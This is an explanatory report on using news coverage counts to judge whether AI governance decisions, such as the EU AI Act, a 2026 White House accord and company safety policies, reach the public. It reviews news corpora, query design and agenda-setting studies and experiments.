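# Using News Coverage to Measure Whether AI Governance Decisions Reach Public Debate

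## What is being measured, from a decision to public debate

Researchers estimate how much attention an issue gets by searching a collection of news and counting the articles about it. Communication scholars have done this for elections and public health for decades, and policy bodies now do it for the governance of artificial intelligence (AI). The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, runs online dashboards that sort AI news by policy area. The method note for these dashboards, OECD's *Event Registry data*, uses a group of articles on the same piece of news as "a measure of news impact". Such counts are hard to interpret mainly because impact on editors is different from impact on the public.

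### AI governance decisions

An AI governance decision is a law, treaty, official rule, voluntary pledge or company safety policy that governs how people develop or use AI, or a change to one. One example is the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, which sorts AI systems by risk, bans a few uses, and puts duties on the makers of high-risk systems and general-purpose models. Those duties take effect in stages over several years, so the decision has no single date. Anyone counting the coverage has to choose between the proposal, the political agreement, the final vote and each later deadline.

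On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "Super Intelligence" being the administration's preferred name for AI. The one-page text calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Trump described the accord as "morally binding", but it is voluntary and creates no legally binding rules, according to *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord At The White House?* (Kanchwala, 2026).

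Company safety policies are less familiar. In them, AI developers set out which dangers they will test their models for, and what they will do or not do if a model fails. Two well-known examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. No legislature votes on these policies, so a company can loosen a promise at any time by posting a new version on its website. Whether outsiders hear of the change may depend on a few reporters who compare the old text with the new.

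### Agendas and salience

Whether a decision reaches the public is a question of public salience, which is how present and important a matter is in people's minds and conversations. Communication scholars usually study it using two ranked lists. The media agenda ranks issues by how much attention the news gives them. The public agenda ranks issues by how important the public considers them, usually based on surveys. Agenda setting is the influence of news attention on which issues the public considers important. AURA Lab's *Agenda-Setting Theory*, a teaching summary from Southern Illinois University Edwardsville, describes this influence as a transfer of salience from media to public that can happen without changing anyone's opinion. For example, people may come to think that AI regulation matters a great deal and still disagree about whether they want more of it.

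Zamith, in *Agenda Setting Theory*, uses "issue salience" for the media attention an issue receives, while AURA Lab uses "salience" for prominence both in the news and in people's minds. Researchers who report that an issue gained salience may therefore have measured its prominence in newspapers or in people's minds, so it is worth checking which.

Agenda research also deals mostly with broad issues, such as the economy or health care, while an AI governance decision is a single event within an issue. Concern about AI could rise in a month when hardly anyone had heard of the particular law or pledge a researcher was tracking, and a survey that ranked issues would not show whether people had heard of it.

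### Four readings of one number

People may use an article count as a proxy for any of four things, and they do not always make clear which. Editorial attention is the effort and space that newsrooms give an issue. Audience reach is the number of people who see the resulting articles. Public awareness is the extent to which people know about the issue afterwards. Public argument is what people then do in response, such as arguing about it at work, posting about it or writing to a representative.

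The amount of news coverage a decision gets can easily differ from how many people hear about it and how much they debate it. A decision can draw hundreds of articles in legal and technology trade publications that few people outside those trades read. One item on an evening broadcast can inform millions of people but add only one to the count of news items. Parents might argue for weeks over a school district's AI rules that only the local paper mentioned.

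An article count most closely measures editorial attention, though it counts a front-page investigation and a two-line brief equally. People who build news databases sometimes claim to measure more. GDELT Project's *Watching Our World Unfold*, the home page of a large free database, promises a record of "how the world is feeling" about events, based on what the world's media publish. In *Media Cloud 2.0*, Bermejo, Bhargava and colleagues (2026) are more careful about their own archive. They call online news reporting a "powerful proxy and fuel" for conversation on social platforms, but acknowledge in the same sentence that fewer readers now get their news from journalism.

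### Where the articles come from

A news corpus is a searchable collection of news articles or data about them. A few corpora are common choices for studies of public attention.

GDELT, the Global Database of Events, Language, and Tone, is free, covers print, broadcast and web news in more than 100 languages, and updates every 15 minutes. For each article, it supplies a web address and data such as the people, places, themes and emotional tone that its software detects. It does not supply the text (El Ouadi and Beskow, 2026, *Comparison of Common Crawl News & GDELT*), so a researcher who wants to read the articles must fetch them one by one.

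Event Registry, the commercial service behind the OECD's dashboards, covers more than 150,000 sources in over 60 languages, according to its *Use the power of AI to turn news content into actionable insights*. Its software groups articles that report the same happening into story clusters, called "events", whether or not the articles share wording.

Media Cloud is a free archive that a non-profit group runs with the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Northeastern University. By December 2025 it held over 1.8 billion stories and was adding almost 400,000 a day. Users can search the full text but, because of copyright, cannot download it.

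Libraries also pay for licensed archives. *Nexis Uni*, the university version of the LexisNexis archive, covers over 17,000 news, legal and business sources. Factiva, a Dow Jones product, has more than 30,000 sources from 200 countries in 32 languages, according to ProQuest, which offers it to universities. ProQuest's own news collection has nearly 2,000 full-text sources, but ProQuest's *Global News From Leading Publishers* dates its archive back to the 1980s. These totals are poor guides to an archive's size because each owner decides what counts as a source. Media Cloud's directory lists more than a million, of which about 26,000 still publish regularly.

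### An invented example

Suppose an AI developer has a safety policy that bars it from releasing a model until outside testers have examined it. The company then posts a new version of the policy that makes outside testing optional. A researcher searches a news corpus for articles from the following week that contain the company's name and either "safety policy" or "safety framework", and finds 240. This example, including the article count, is invented.

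To conclude from the new document that the change reached public debate, the researcher has to connect eight points in order: decision, article, inclusion in a corpus, match to a query, count, audience, awareness and debate. The inference can fail between any two consecutive points, and some failures raise the count while others lower it.

### From decision to article

A decision becomes an article only if a journalist learns of it and an editor thinks it worth running. A quiet edit to a web page may go unnoticed or lose out to other news. On the day of the White House accord, as Basu recounts, Trump also signed an order on what the government should call AI, OpenAI held its developer conference, and *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings. A small company that changed its safety policy that afternoon would have had little chance of coverage,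 whatever the merits of the change. Low coverage in such a case reflects competing news as much as the decision.

Basu's article creates the opposite problem because it covers the accord, the OpenAI conference and Anthropic's leaked share prospectus in a few hundred words. Separate searches for the three subjects would each count it as one whole article.

### From article to corpus

A corpus may be missing articles that were published. Bermejo and colleagues list the usual causes: paywalls, sites that block automated collection, formats that the software cannot capture, and breakdowns. Media Cloud also has data for an outlet only from the day it began collecting that outlet's feed. Licensed archives have gaps too. *Nexis Uni & other newspaper archives*, a Radboud University library guide, warns that copyright keeps some articles from particular newspapers out of the database.

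Klimin (2026), in *ReGKG-2025*, documents a gap in GDELT's article-level data from 14 June to 2 July 2025, with 1,665 consecutive 15-minute files missing. If the invented company had changed its policy in the third week of that June, a researcher using those files would have found no coverage because of the outage, even if news sites had reported the change. The choice of corpus also affects the result, even when GDELT is working. El Ouadi and Beskow found that GDELT and Common Crawl News, another free archive of similar size, shared only 5.4% of their news sites.

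### From corpus to query

The researcher sees only the articles that match the query. Precision is the share of those articles that are relevant, and recall is the share of all relevant articles that the query matches. In the invented example, an article about the company's earnings that mentions the safety policy in passing lowers precision. An article that describes the change in detail but calls the document "its testing rules" lowers recall because the query misses it.

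A search rule that excludes more irrelevant articles also tends to miss more relevant ones. The OECD assigns an article to a policy area if it concerns AI and its title or abstract contains at least one term from a prepared list. This excludes articles that mention a topic only in passing deep in the text, but it misses relevant articles that use none of the listed terms in the title or abstract. A search of headlines and summaries for "accord" would miss Basu's article, which uses the word in neither place. The same search would find *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), which covers the same signing. Widening the query to "Super Intelligence" helps a little, but it also brings in stories about the order that told federal agencies to adopt the term, and older writing about superintelligence in the sense of machines far more capable than people.

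### From matches to a count

A coverage count is the number of articles in a news corpus that match a query in a given period, here 240. Dividing the count by all articles, or by all AI articles, in the same corpus and period gives a share of coverage. If the invented corpus took in 2 million articles that week, 60,000 of them about AI, the 240 make up 0.012% of all news and 0.4% of AI news. Media Cloud shows both a count and a percentage for every search, using all stories from the selected outlets as the denominator. The share is safer for comparing different months because the size of the corpus changes.

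Neither figure measures how many newsrooms did their own reporting. Under syndication, many outlets publish the same text, usually from a news agency or a shared owner, so 240 articles might be 240 separate reports or a few agency stories reprinted many times. The figures also don't account for the baseline, which is the number of articles researchers would expect that week anyway. A count of 240 is slightly above the baseline for a company that the query usually finds in 200 articles a week, but far above it for a company that it usually finds in five.

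Counting story clusters instead of articles removes some of the repetition, but Event Registry's clusters cannot show whether the press overlooked an important decision. Event Registry's *What are events?* defines an event as a significant happening that multiple sources report, on the grounds that "if something is significant enough, various news publishers will report about it". Using this definition to look for overlooked decisions is circular, because a decision that nobody reported never becomes an event.

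### From count to public

The corpus records what outlets published but not how many people read it, so an article in a national newspaper and one on a site with 50 readers count equally. To estimate the audience, a researcher needs readership figures or page views, and much of the reading now happens on social platforms. Bermejo and colleagues note that those platforms have progressively closed the interfaces through which researchers collected data, which makes it hard to trace how a news story spreads beyond the open web.

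People who see an article may still not know about the decision. They may scroll past the headline, or read the piece and remember only that an AI company was in trouble. Surveys can measure awareness if interviewers ask about the decision itself and not about AI in general. Awareness can also rise without any increase in debate, because people who know about the decision may consider it unimportant and never mention it to anyone.

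Public debate can also lead to news coverage. AURA Lab cautions in its summary that heavy coverage may follow public concern as much as lead it, and that real-world events can drive both. If two of the invented company's engineers resigned in protest and a senator took up their complaint, reporters would write about the dispute, and those articles would be counted among the 240. The count would then partly reflect public argument, but among people reporters already quote, which is weak evidence about everyone else.

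## Surveys compared with coverage: the agenda-setting studies

The oldest way to find out whether coverage reaches the wider public is to count news stories on each issue, survey people about their concerns, and compare the two lists. In *The Agenda-Setting Role of the Mass Media*, McCombs counts more than 300 published studies that document the influence of news on public concern. These studies are the main reason people treat article counts as evidence about the public. But most of them deal with broad issues such as crime or foreign policy, and the size of the effect depends heavily on how the researcher set up the comparison.

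### Chapel Hill, 1968

Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw made the first such comparison during the 1968 US presidential campaign and published it in 1972 as *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*. Between 18 September and 6 October they interviewed 100 registered voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina. They chose only undecided voters because they expected them to be the most open to campaign news. According to David Weiss's *Agenda-Setting Theory* (2009), an entry in the *Encyclopedia of Communication Theory*, interviewers asked what the voters were "most concerned about these days" and which two or three things the government should concentrate on, regardless of what politicians were saying.

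Over roughly the same weeks, McCombs and Shaw collected political news from nine outlets these voters used: four local newspapers, *The New York Times*, *Time*, *Newsweek*, and the NBC and CBS evening broadcasts. Coders sorted the items into 15 categories, some for issues and some for other campaign news, and marked each item as major or minor. A television story was major if it ran for at least 45 seconds or was one of the three lead stories. A newspaper story was major if it led the front page, or if it ran under a three-column headline and at least a third of its text was about politics.

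McCombs and Shaw correlated the emphasis that the news gave to five issues with the emphasis that voters gave them. The issues were foreign policy, law and order, fiscal policy, public welfare and civil rights. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no relation, and −1 means complete reversal. The correlation was .967 for major news items and .979 for minor ones.

McCombs and Shaw also checked whether voters simply noticed whatever their favoured candidate talked about. They took the voters among the 100 who were leaning towards a candidate and compared their concerns with all the news, then with the news about their own side alone. The concerns matched all the news better in 18 of 24 comparisons. McCombs and Shaw still concede that correlations do not prove agenda setting and are only what one would expect if it occurred. Later summaries tend to drop this caution. Weiss, for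 example, credits them with proposing a "straightforward, one-way, causal relationship".

### How little five ranks can prove

A correlation of .97 sounds like near-certainty, but with five issues it is easy to get a high number. The usual measure for two rankings is Spearman's coefficient:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of issues and d is the difference between an issue's ranks on the two lists. With five issues, the denominator is 5 × 24 = 120. Suppose foreign policy ranks first and law and order second in the news, voters reverse those two, and the other three issues rank the same on both lists. Two issues each differ by one rank, so Σd² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/120, or .90.

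There are also only 120 ways to order five issues. One matches the media's order exactly and four differ from it by a single swap of adjacent issues, so a random ordering would reach a correlation of .90 or higher 5 times in 120, or about 4% of the time. That is just under the 5% threshold social scientists conventionally use. A correlation of .50 is much weaker evidence, because 27 of the 120 orderings, more than a fifth, do at least that well. With four issues, even a perfect match would occur by chance once in 24 tries.

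A rank correlation across five untied items can only be 1, .90, .80 and so on, so the published .967 must reflect ties or something finer than plain ranks. That helps a little, but the comparison still has only five data points, however many voters answered and however many articles the coders read. A study that ranked five AI topics by coverage (say copyright, deepfakes, jobs, children's safety and company safety policies) and compared them with a poll would have the same weakness.

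### Gallup's "most important problem" question

To measure the public's agenda, many later researchers used an open-ended question from the polling company Gallup, which asks Americans to name the most important problem facing the country. Gallup has asked it since 1939, and every month since 2001, according to its *Race Relations as the Nation's Most Important Problem*. Gallup's *What Most Important Problem Says About Election* lists top answers that a historian would expect: war in March 1948, race relations in September 1963, Vietnam in October 1968, and inflation throughout 1979.

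The question is useful for measuring salience because interviewers offer no list that could suggest issues to respondents, and the wording has stayed consistent enough to compare decades. But it asks about problems, so someone who cares a great deal about an issue that is going well may never mention it. It also works poorly for issues that few people name. If 10 people in a sample of 1,000 name an issue, its score is 1%, with a margin of error of about 0.6 points either way. Public concern could grow by half, to 1.5%, and the poll could not reliably detect the change.

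AI policy raises a further difficulty because many of the arguments for it concern harms that have yet to happen. Overbeck, Tenenboim-Weinblatt and Baden (2025), in *Projecting tomorrow's challenges*, argue that agenda researchers have confused importance with urgency. They separate an immediate agenda, of problems people consider most urgent, from a delayed agenda, of issues people consider most important for the future. Using surveys from the 2022 French presidential election and from Israel during the 2023–2024 war in Gaza, they found that matters close to people's lives ranked higher on the immediate agenda, while more distant ones gained importance on the delayed agenda. News exposure could raise an issue's salience without moving it from one agenda to the other. So a person could read about AI regulation, come to think it matters for the next twenty years, and still name inflation in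 a Gallup poll.

### From one month to a decade

G. Ray Funkhouser extended the comparison from a single campaign to a whole decade. In *The Issues of the Sixties* (1973), he compared American news magazines' coverage of 14 issues with the answers to Gallup's question and found a correlation of .78. This is lower than the Chapel Hill figure but better evidence, because a correlation this high across 14 ranks would almost never occur by chance.

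*Trends in Media Coverage of the Issues of the ′60s* (Funkhouser, 1973) also compared coverage with what was happening in the country and found a poor fit. It concludes that prominent issues did not necessarily deserve the attention at the times they received it. This matters for anyone who uses coverage to measure how serious a problem is, and it also bears on the question of cause.

McCombs reports that the vast majority of comparisons between media and public rankings reach .50 or better. The examples he gives vary a good deal:

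| Place and period | News compared with public concern | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 1960s | News magazines | .78 |
| Machida City, Japan, 1986 mayoral election | Four newspapers over three weeks | .39 |
| Britain, 1990–2000 | International coverage in *The Times* | .54 |
| Pamplona, Spain, spring 1995 | Two local newspapers and television news over two weeks | .90, .72 and .66 |
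| Buenos Aires, September 1997 | Five newspapers | .43 |
| Buenos Aires, October 1997 | Newspapers as election day approached | .80 |

The Machida result rests on seven issues, and about one random ordering in five would match at least as closely. For the 1995 comparison of six local issues in Pamplona, Weaver, McCombs and Shaw report correlations of .73, .63 and .56 in *Agenda-Setting Research*, well below the figures in McCombs's summary. The difference might come from the choice of statistic. If two separate pairs of neighbouring issues trade places in a list of six, the correlation is .89 by Spearman's formula but .73 by Kendall's, which counts how many pairs of issues stand in the same order on both lists. Without knowing which measure was used, a reader can't tell how close the match was.

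The studies also differ in how far back they measured coverage, from two weeks in Pamplona to a month in Chapel Hill. There is no standard window. If a governance decision makes news for three days, averaging over a month might hide the effect completely.

Stone (1981), working with McCombs, measured news magazine coverage in both column inches and number of stories, and the two measures correlated at .90 across topics. This suggests that counting stories ranks broad topics about as well as measuring column inches, which takes more work. But news magazines in the 1970s were few and fairly uniform, so the finding may not hold for databases that mix two-line briefs and long investigations from thousands of websites.

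### Which agenda moves first

A match between two lists could mean that news shapes public concern or that editors follow their readers' concerns. To test which, Shaw and McCombs interviewed the same voters more than once (a panel design) in Charlotte, North Carolina, in 1972. If the newspaper shaped voters' concerns, its June agenda should match the voters' October agenda better than the voters' June agenda matches the newspaper's October agenda. The correlations were .51 and .19, which suggests that the newspaper influenced the voters. But something else, such as the candidates' speeches, could still have influenced the newspaper quickly and the voters slowly.

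Geiß (2022), in *A Matter of Perspective?*, ran a much larger test on surveys from the German elections of 2009, 2013 and 2017, covering 23 issues. To see how far the answer depends on the method, he analysed the same data in 20 ways, combining five study designs with four ways of estimating what each person had seen in the news. His strongest design for establishing cause compared changes in a person's concerns between two interviews with the coverage they had probably seen in between.

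Geiß's method of estimating exposure is worth following because it is much more careful than a count, which gives every story a weight of 1. He weights each story for each person by multiplying its recency, its prominence and the person's chance of exposure to it. For example, if the analysis looks back 14 days, a story published eight days before the interview keeps half its force, because Geiß assumes the effect fades steadily. If the story was poorly placed, its prominence might be 0.3. If the person uses that outlet six days out of seven, the chance of exposure is about 0.86. The story's weight is then 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.86, or about 0.13, compared with 1 for a front-page story published the day before the interview in an outlet the person always uses.

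All 20 analyses supported the agenda-setting hypothesis, which is strong evidence that the relationship is not just an artefact of one method. But the size of the effect varied substantially with the method, so an estimate of how much of public concern is explained by coverage means little unless the study's design is also given.

Gruszczynski and Wagner (2017) argue in *Information Flow in the 21st Century* that mainstream outlets can now track their audiences' interests so closely that public interest, and attention from niche media, may shape the mainstream agenda. An editor who sees that readers click on stories about AI and jobs has a reason to commission more of them. This does not refute the panel results, because influence can run both ways at once. But it does mean that a rise in articles about an AI law could be a response to public interest that began elsewhere, perhaps on a forum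 or in a workplace.

### Issues people do not meet in daily life

Weaver and colleagues judge the evidence for agenda-setting from scores of studies to be mixed but positive on the whole, and stronger for unobtrusive issues, which do not directly touch most people's lives, such as foreign policy. People learn about inflation at the supermarket whether or not a newspaper mentions it, but hardly anyone learns about a treaty negotiation except through the news.

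Most AI governance decisions are unobtrusive in this sense. Many people use chatbots in daily life, but almost nobody comes across a company's rules for testing a model before release. If the public learns of such a decision at all, it is probably through the news, so a count of articles is more useful here than it would be for, say, petrol prices.

Whether coverage affects people's priorities also depends on how much they care about the topic, so the same article may influence one reader and not another. McCombs explains these differences by people's need for orientation, which combines how relevant a topic seems to them and how uncertain they feel about it. Among people with a low need, the correlation between their own agenda and the media's was .05 for television and .29 for newspapers. Among those with a high need, it was .55 for television and .68 for newspapers.

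McCombs's example of agenda-setting failing is President Clinton's affair with Monica Lewinsky. Coverage was enormous and lasted for months, yet by McCombs's account the public rejected the scandal as a basis for judging the president. This fits poorly with the claim about unobtrusive issues, because Weaver and colleagues name government scandal as one of their examples. People depend on the news for information about issues distant from daily life, but that doesn't make them think the information matters. An AI safety policy is distant, which predicts a strong effect, but it is also of doubtful relevance to many readers, which predicts a weak one. The survey literature doesn't show which condition would matter more.

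### Thresholds and competition

Doubling the number of articles does not necessarily double public concern. W. Russell Neuman proposed in *The Threshold of Public Attention* (1990) that concern responds to coverage along an S-shaped curve. It barely rises while coverage is light, then rises quickly, then slows as fewer people remain who could become concerned. Geiß's review of earlier research is consistent with this, since the patterns that agenda setting predicts are more likely to appear when coverage changes sharply. Politicians seem to respond similarly. In US data for 1996 to 2006, one more story on a topic had a greater effect on attention in Congress when it came during a media storm, a sudden and large surge in coverage.

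On a curve like this, the invented company whose policy change drew 240 articles may have succeeded by the standards of its trade press without affecting the public. Going from 5 articles to 240 is a 48-fold rise, but both figures could be on the flat part of the curve. The threshold for AI issues is unknown, and it probably changes with whatever else is in the news.

Zhu (1992), in *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction*, treats issues as competing for limited attention. Gallup's question makes this competition almost certain, because people who name one problem generally leave out the others. If a war breaks out, concern about AI can therefore fall even in a month of heavy AI coverage. A researcher who looked only at AI articles and survey answers naming AI would wrongly conclude that the coverage had no effect.

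### How attention fades

*Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), by the economist Anthony Downs, describes how public interest in a problem tends to fade after a surge. In the first stage of his issue-attention cycle, the problem exists but gets little public notice. The public then discovers it with alarm and is enthusiastic about solving it quickly. Next, people realise how much a solution would cost, interest declines, and the issue settles into a long period of occasional attention. Downs thought interest could fall even if the problem had not improved.

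Global warming is a well-documented early example. Craig Trumbo measured news about it from 1981 to 1992 in column inches and broadcast minutes, along with the responses of several groups, according to the National Association of Science Writers' *Setting The Agenda On Global Warming*. His seven measures peaked between 1989 and 1990 and then declined. The problem did not go away, and climate change later returned as a public issue. *The Dynamics of Public Attention to Climate Change* (Chen, 2020) revisits Downs's cycle to examine attention to the subject in today's mix of traditional and social media.

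AIDS fits less well because it stayed in the news for years. In *AIDS in the 1980s*, Rogers, Dearing and Chang (1991) argue that theories of fleeting attention have difficulty explaining this persistence. They argue that theories of competition do too, since a persistent issue must keep winning space over new ones.

The timing of this cycle matters for AI laws. The later stages of the European Union's AI Act may be the ones that change what companies do. If enthusiasm came with the vote, the deadlines could fall during the decline and pass almost unnoticed. A researcher who counted only articles from around the vote would then overestimate how much the public followed the law.

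### Many audiences

The Chapel Hill voters all chose from nearly the same nine outlets, and the original theory assumed there was one media agenda to transmit. There is real but modest evidence that the effect has weakened since then. Geiß found that agenda-setting effects on individuals became significantly weaker at later German elections, though not steadily, and his data end in 2017. In Sweden, Adam Shehata and Jesper Strömbäck found that issues with more coverage in traditional news tended to seem more important to the public over time, and they saw a continuing role for traditional media alongside social media.

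*Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a study of Swedish news about AI, uses Shehata and Strömbäck's result to argue that the number of articles on AI matters because coverage affects what Swedes consider important. Most AI news tracking relies on this inference. It is reasonable for AI as an issue but much weaker for a single AI law, because Shehata and Strömbäck did not measure whether people had heard of particular laws.

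Social media let researchers observe what people discuss without surveying them. In *The Dynamics of Public Attention*, Neuman, Guggenheim and colleagues (2014) tracked 29 political issues through traditional and social media during 2012. Attention in the two was correlated, but they found a "complex and dynamic interaction" instead of a one-way flow from news to audience, and each side responded partly to its own influences. The correlation is encouraging for anyone using article counts to measure public debate, but an issue can still get heavy attention on social media in a week when news outlets are focused on other stories.

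Zhang (2021) treats survey answers and social media expression as two versions of the public agenda. The two can differ without either being wrong, because a survey sample includes people who never post, while a platform's posts may come mainly from its most active users. Survey answers are closer to showing which issues are salient to people, while posts are closer to public argument.

Agreement between media and audience also varies by subject. *Network Analysis in Communication Research* (2026) describes how Hsiao and Hindman (2026) compared right-wing American news on YouTube with the comments beneath it. The comments overlapped more with coverage of elections than with coverage of the pandemic or Black Lives Matter. Viewers can turn the discussion to another subject, so fifty comments under a video on an AI treaty might all be about immigration.

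### Shared causes and averaged people

Events may move the news and the public separately. When a bank collapses, for example, reporters cover it and depositors panic, so the two agendas can match although neither influenced the other. *Network Analysis in Communication Research* still treats common events as an alternative explanation for such matches, including one between US news and Gallup data from 2007 to 2011.

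Real events could drive both news coverage and public concern, so the best evidence that coverage affects concern comes from cases in which the news and the facts went in different directions. In Texas, between 1992 and 1994, the share of people who named crime as the most important problem rose from 2% to more than a third while the crime rate was falling. Salma Ghanem, as described by Weaver and colleagues, found a correlation of .70 between crime coverage in Texas newspapers and later public concern over two and a half years. For stories that presented crime as a threat to the average person, the correlation was .78. Because the crime rate was falling, actual crime can't easily explain the result, but politicians who campaigned on crime could have driven both coverage and concern. To exclude such causes, researchers have to control the news themselves, as in an experiment.

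The data also usually describe whole populations. McCombs and Shaw built their ranking of Chapel Hill voters' concerns from the answers of 100 people who each named a few, so the ranking may not have been held by any one voter. If 30% of a town's news is about crime and 30% of its residents name crime as their main worry, the figures match, but the worried residents might be the ones who never read the paper. Statisticians call the mistake of inferring individual behaviour from group figures an ecological fallacy.

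Geiß's explanation for the gap between group and individual results is more favorable to agenda setting. Many people may respond to coverage, but by amounts that depend on their circumstances and are not proportional to how much they saw. The effect would then look strong for the population and weak for any one person. He finds the effect in all five designs, including the two that follow individuals, which is the best available evidence against the claim that agenda setting is only an artifact of averaging. The finding is less useful for predicting how many people a particular batch of articles will reach.

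### Broad issues and single decisions

Almost everything above concerns long-running issues that people can name unprompted, not single decisions. If articles about the White House accord of September 2026 doubled the attention Americans gave to AI, a survey asking for the most important problem would record the increase under "AI", or perhaps "technology", along with every worry about jobs, chatbots and electricity bills. Coverage of the decision could also be a tiny share of all AI coverage, and researchers could then learn almost nothing about the decision from a strong correlation for AI as a whole.

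A few studies come closer to the scale of a single decision. Agenda researchers distinguish the issues people think about from the aspects of an issue they think about, and call the influence of news on those aspects second-level or attribute agenda setting. McCombs cites a project to build a large artificial lake in central Indiana, where local newspaper coverage of six aspects of the project correlated at .71 with the aspects people had in mind. The effect is therefore possible at the scale of a single project. But a correlation across six aspects has hardly more data points than one across five issues, and local residents had a closer interest in the lake than most citizens have in an AI developer's testing rules.

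In 1992, the last British governor of Hong Kong announced plans to widen public participation in elections to the Legislative Council, and pollsters then tracked opinion about him for 52 consecutive weeks. McCombs reports that coverage of the proposals in three leading newspapers strongly influenced how people rated his overall performance. Researchers call this priming, meaning that news attention to a subject leads people to use that subject when they judge a leader. This governance proposal did reach public opinion, but it was among the city's biggest political stories for a year. The polls also measured approval of the governor, so the public's knowledge of the proposals can only be inferred.

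Policy announcements seem to influence public discussion less than the news about them does. *Second level agenda setting effects of news media* (2025) compares the two across three social media platforms. The announcements had a small effect on which aspects of an issue people discussed, and the effect differed by platform. Discussion on YouTube responded most to both media and policy agendas. If these findings hold for AI, publishing a new rule on a government website will do little to start public discussion, and news coverage is the better place to look for an effect.

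Researchers can also follow one story at a time instead of ranking issues. *Media agenda setting and online search traffic* (2010) compares the volume of print, broadcast and web coverage of breaking news with the volume of online searches for the same events. A search for the name of a law is a far more specific sign of interest than a poll answer about the nation's problems, and it appears within hours. However, only people who already know the law's name can search for it that way.

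## Experiments that change what the news covers

Events can drive both news coverage and public concern, and editors may follow their readers, so comparing coverage with concern cannot show how much of the concern came from the coverage. To measure that effect, researchers need cases in which the coverage differed but the events were the same.

Researchers have looked for accidents that gave news to some people and not to others. Gary King's lecture slides, *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas* (2019), list a few, such as a hill that blocks a television signal from some homes, or the arrival of Fox News in some towns before others. These comparisons still assume that the homes or towns were otherwise alike. Researchers can instead ask people how much news they follow, but Larry Bartels (1993) warns in *Messages received* that errors in their answers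 may produce artificial correlations with their political opinions. National news is harder still to study because almost anyone may see a story or hear about it from a friend, which leaves no unexposed group for comparison.

Researchers can avoid much of this by randomly choosing whether or when a story runs, so that the choice doesn't depend on the week's events or the public's mood. Over enough random choices, any consistent difference in what people say or think must come from the story.

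### Edited newscasts

Iyengar, Peters and Kinder (1982) reported two small experiments of this kind in *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News Programs*. They recruited residents of New Haven, Connecticut, through classified advertisements and paid them $20 to come to converted offices at Yale on six consecutive days. On the first day participants rated the importance of eight national problems. On the next four days they watched what they believed were recordings of the previous evening's network news, but the researchers had cut some stories and spliced in older ones from a television archive. Participants rated the problems again on the last day, 24 hours after the final broadcast.

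In the first experiment, in November 1980, 13 people saw 18 minutes of stories about weaknesses in American defence over the four days, while 15 people saw none. Defence rose from sixth to second in the first group's ranking and did not change in the second group's. In February 1981 the researchers showed three new groups heavy coverage of defence, pollution or inflation. Defence rose from sixth to fourth and pollution from fifth to second in the groups that saw those stories. Inflation did not move, probably because participants had already given it an average of 18.5 out of 20.

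Participants who thought of more objections to the stories changed their ratings less, and those who knew more about politics objected more. How much participants remembered of the stories made no detectable difference. Few people know much about AI governance, so they might raise few objections to coverage of it.

The experiments are good evidence that coverage can raise viewers' concern about an issue, but poor evidence of how much. The groups were tiny, and the researchers randomly assigned whole viewing sessions of five to ten people, not individuals. Even the second experiment therefore had only three independent sessions for each problem, and people who watch together may influence one another. Participants were also paid to watch and saw a lot of coverage of one subject. In *News That Matters*, Iyengar and Kinder later combined a longer series of edited broadcasts with opinion surveys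 and again found that issues with extended coverage became more important to viewers.

In September 2020, David Broockman and Joshua Kalla paid regular Fox News viewers to watch CNN. Of the 763 people in their sample (Fortune, 2022), more than 300 were paid $15 an hour to switch, and they averaged nearly six hours of CNN a week (*Columbia Journalism Review* [CJR], 2022). In an interview with the research network EGAP (*Priority Theme Spotlight*), Broockman and Kalla say the switch significantly affected which issues participants saw as important. The researchers did not change what the networks covered, only what these participants watched.

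### Real outlets and a coin toss

King's lecture was about a much larger experiment, which did change the coverage. It is reported in King, Schneer and White (2017), *How the news media activate public expression and influence national agendas*. The researchers spent nearly five years building relationships with news outlets, which do not normally let outsiders decide when a story runs. Forty-eight mostly small outlets took part, including *The Nation*, *Ms. Magazine*, *High Country News* and *Truthout*. Seventeen were in trial runs and 33 in the main experiments, with two in both.

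Each experiment went as follows:

1. The researchers chose one of 11 broad policy areas, such as immigration, climate or jobs.
2. Two to five outlets volunteered to work together as a "pack". The average was 3.1.
3. The pack picked a specific subject within the area, which the researchers had to approve, and each outlet prepared about one article. Breaking news was out, because the articles had to stay fresh until a date nobody yet knew.
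4. The researchers chose two consecutive weeks that they expected to be similar. They would not have used immigration, for example, if the president was due to give a speech on it in either week.
5. A coin toss decided in which of the two weeks the outlets would publish, usually starting on a Tuesday. In the other week the outlets tried not to publish more than usual on the subject.
6. The researchers compared page views and Twitter posts over six days in each week, using the full stream of public tweets.

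They ran 35 of these experiments between October 2014 and March 2016. The outlets published an average of 10.66 articles in the policy area in the chosen weeks and 7.72 in the comparison weeks, so an experiment added about three articles to the national news on average.

### What rose by 62.7%

Those three articles raised the number of Twitter posts in the broad policy area by 13,166 over the week, which is 62.7% of one average day's volume. This implies a normal volume of about 21,000 posts a day, or 126,000 over the six days, so the rise across the whole period was 10.4%. The Harvard Gazette, the university's news publication, reports that discussion rose by more than 62 percent but doesn't mention that this is relative to a single day's volume. A reader would naturally apply the figure to the whole period and overestimate the effect sixfold.

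King and colleagues estimate that posts rose by 19.4%, or 4,442 posts, on the first day and that the effect declined to about zero by the sixth. These figures come from a statistical model that assumes a steady change from day to day. The supplement also gives the raw differences between the paired weeks, which are much less regular. The table converts these differences from logarithms to percentages.

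| Day after publication | Median experiment | Average experiment | Middle half of experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +5% | +23% | −16% to +28% |
| 2 | +12% | +17% | −7% to +51% |
| 3 | +12% | +1% | −4% to +30% |
| 4 | +2% | +5% | −18% to +41% |
| 5 | +8% | +15% | −21% to +40% |
| 6 | +3% | −2% | −27% to +42% |

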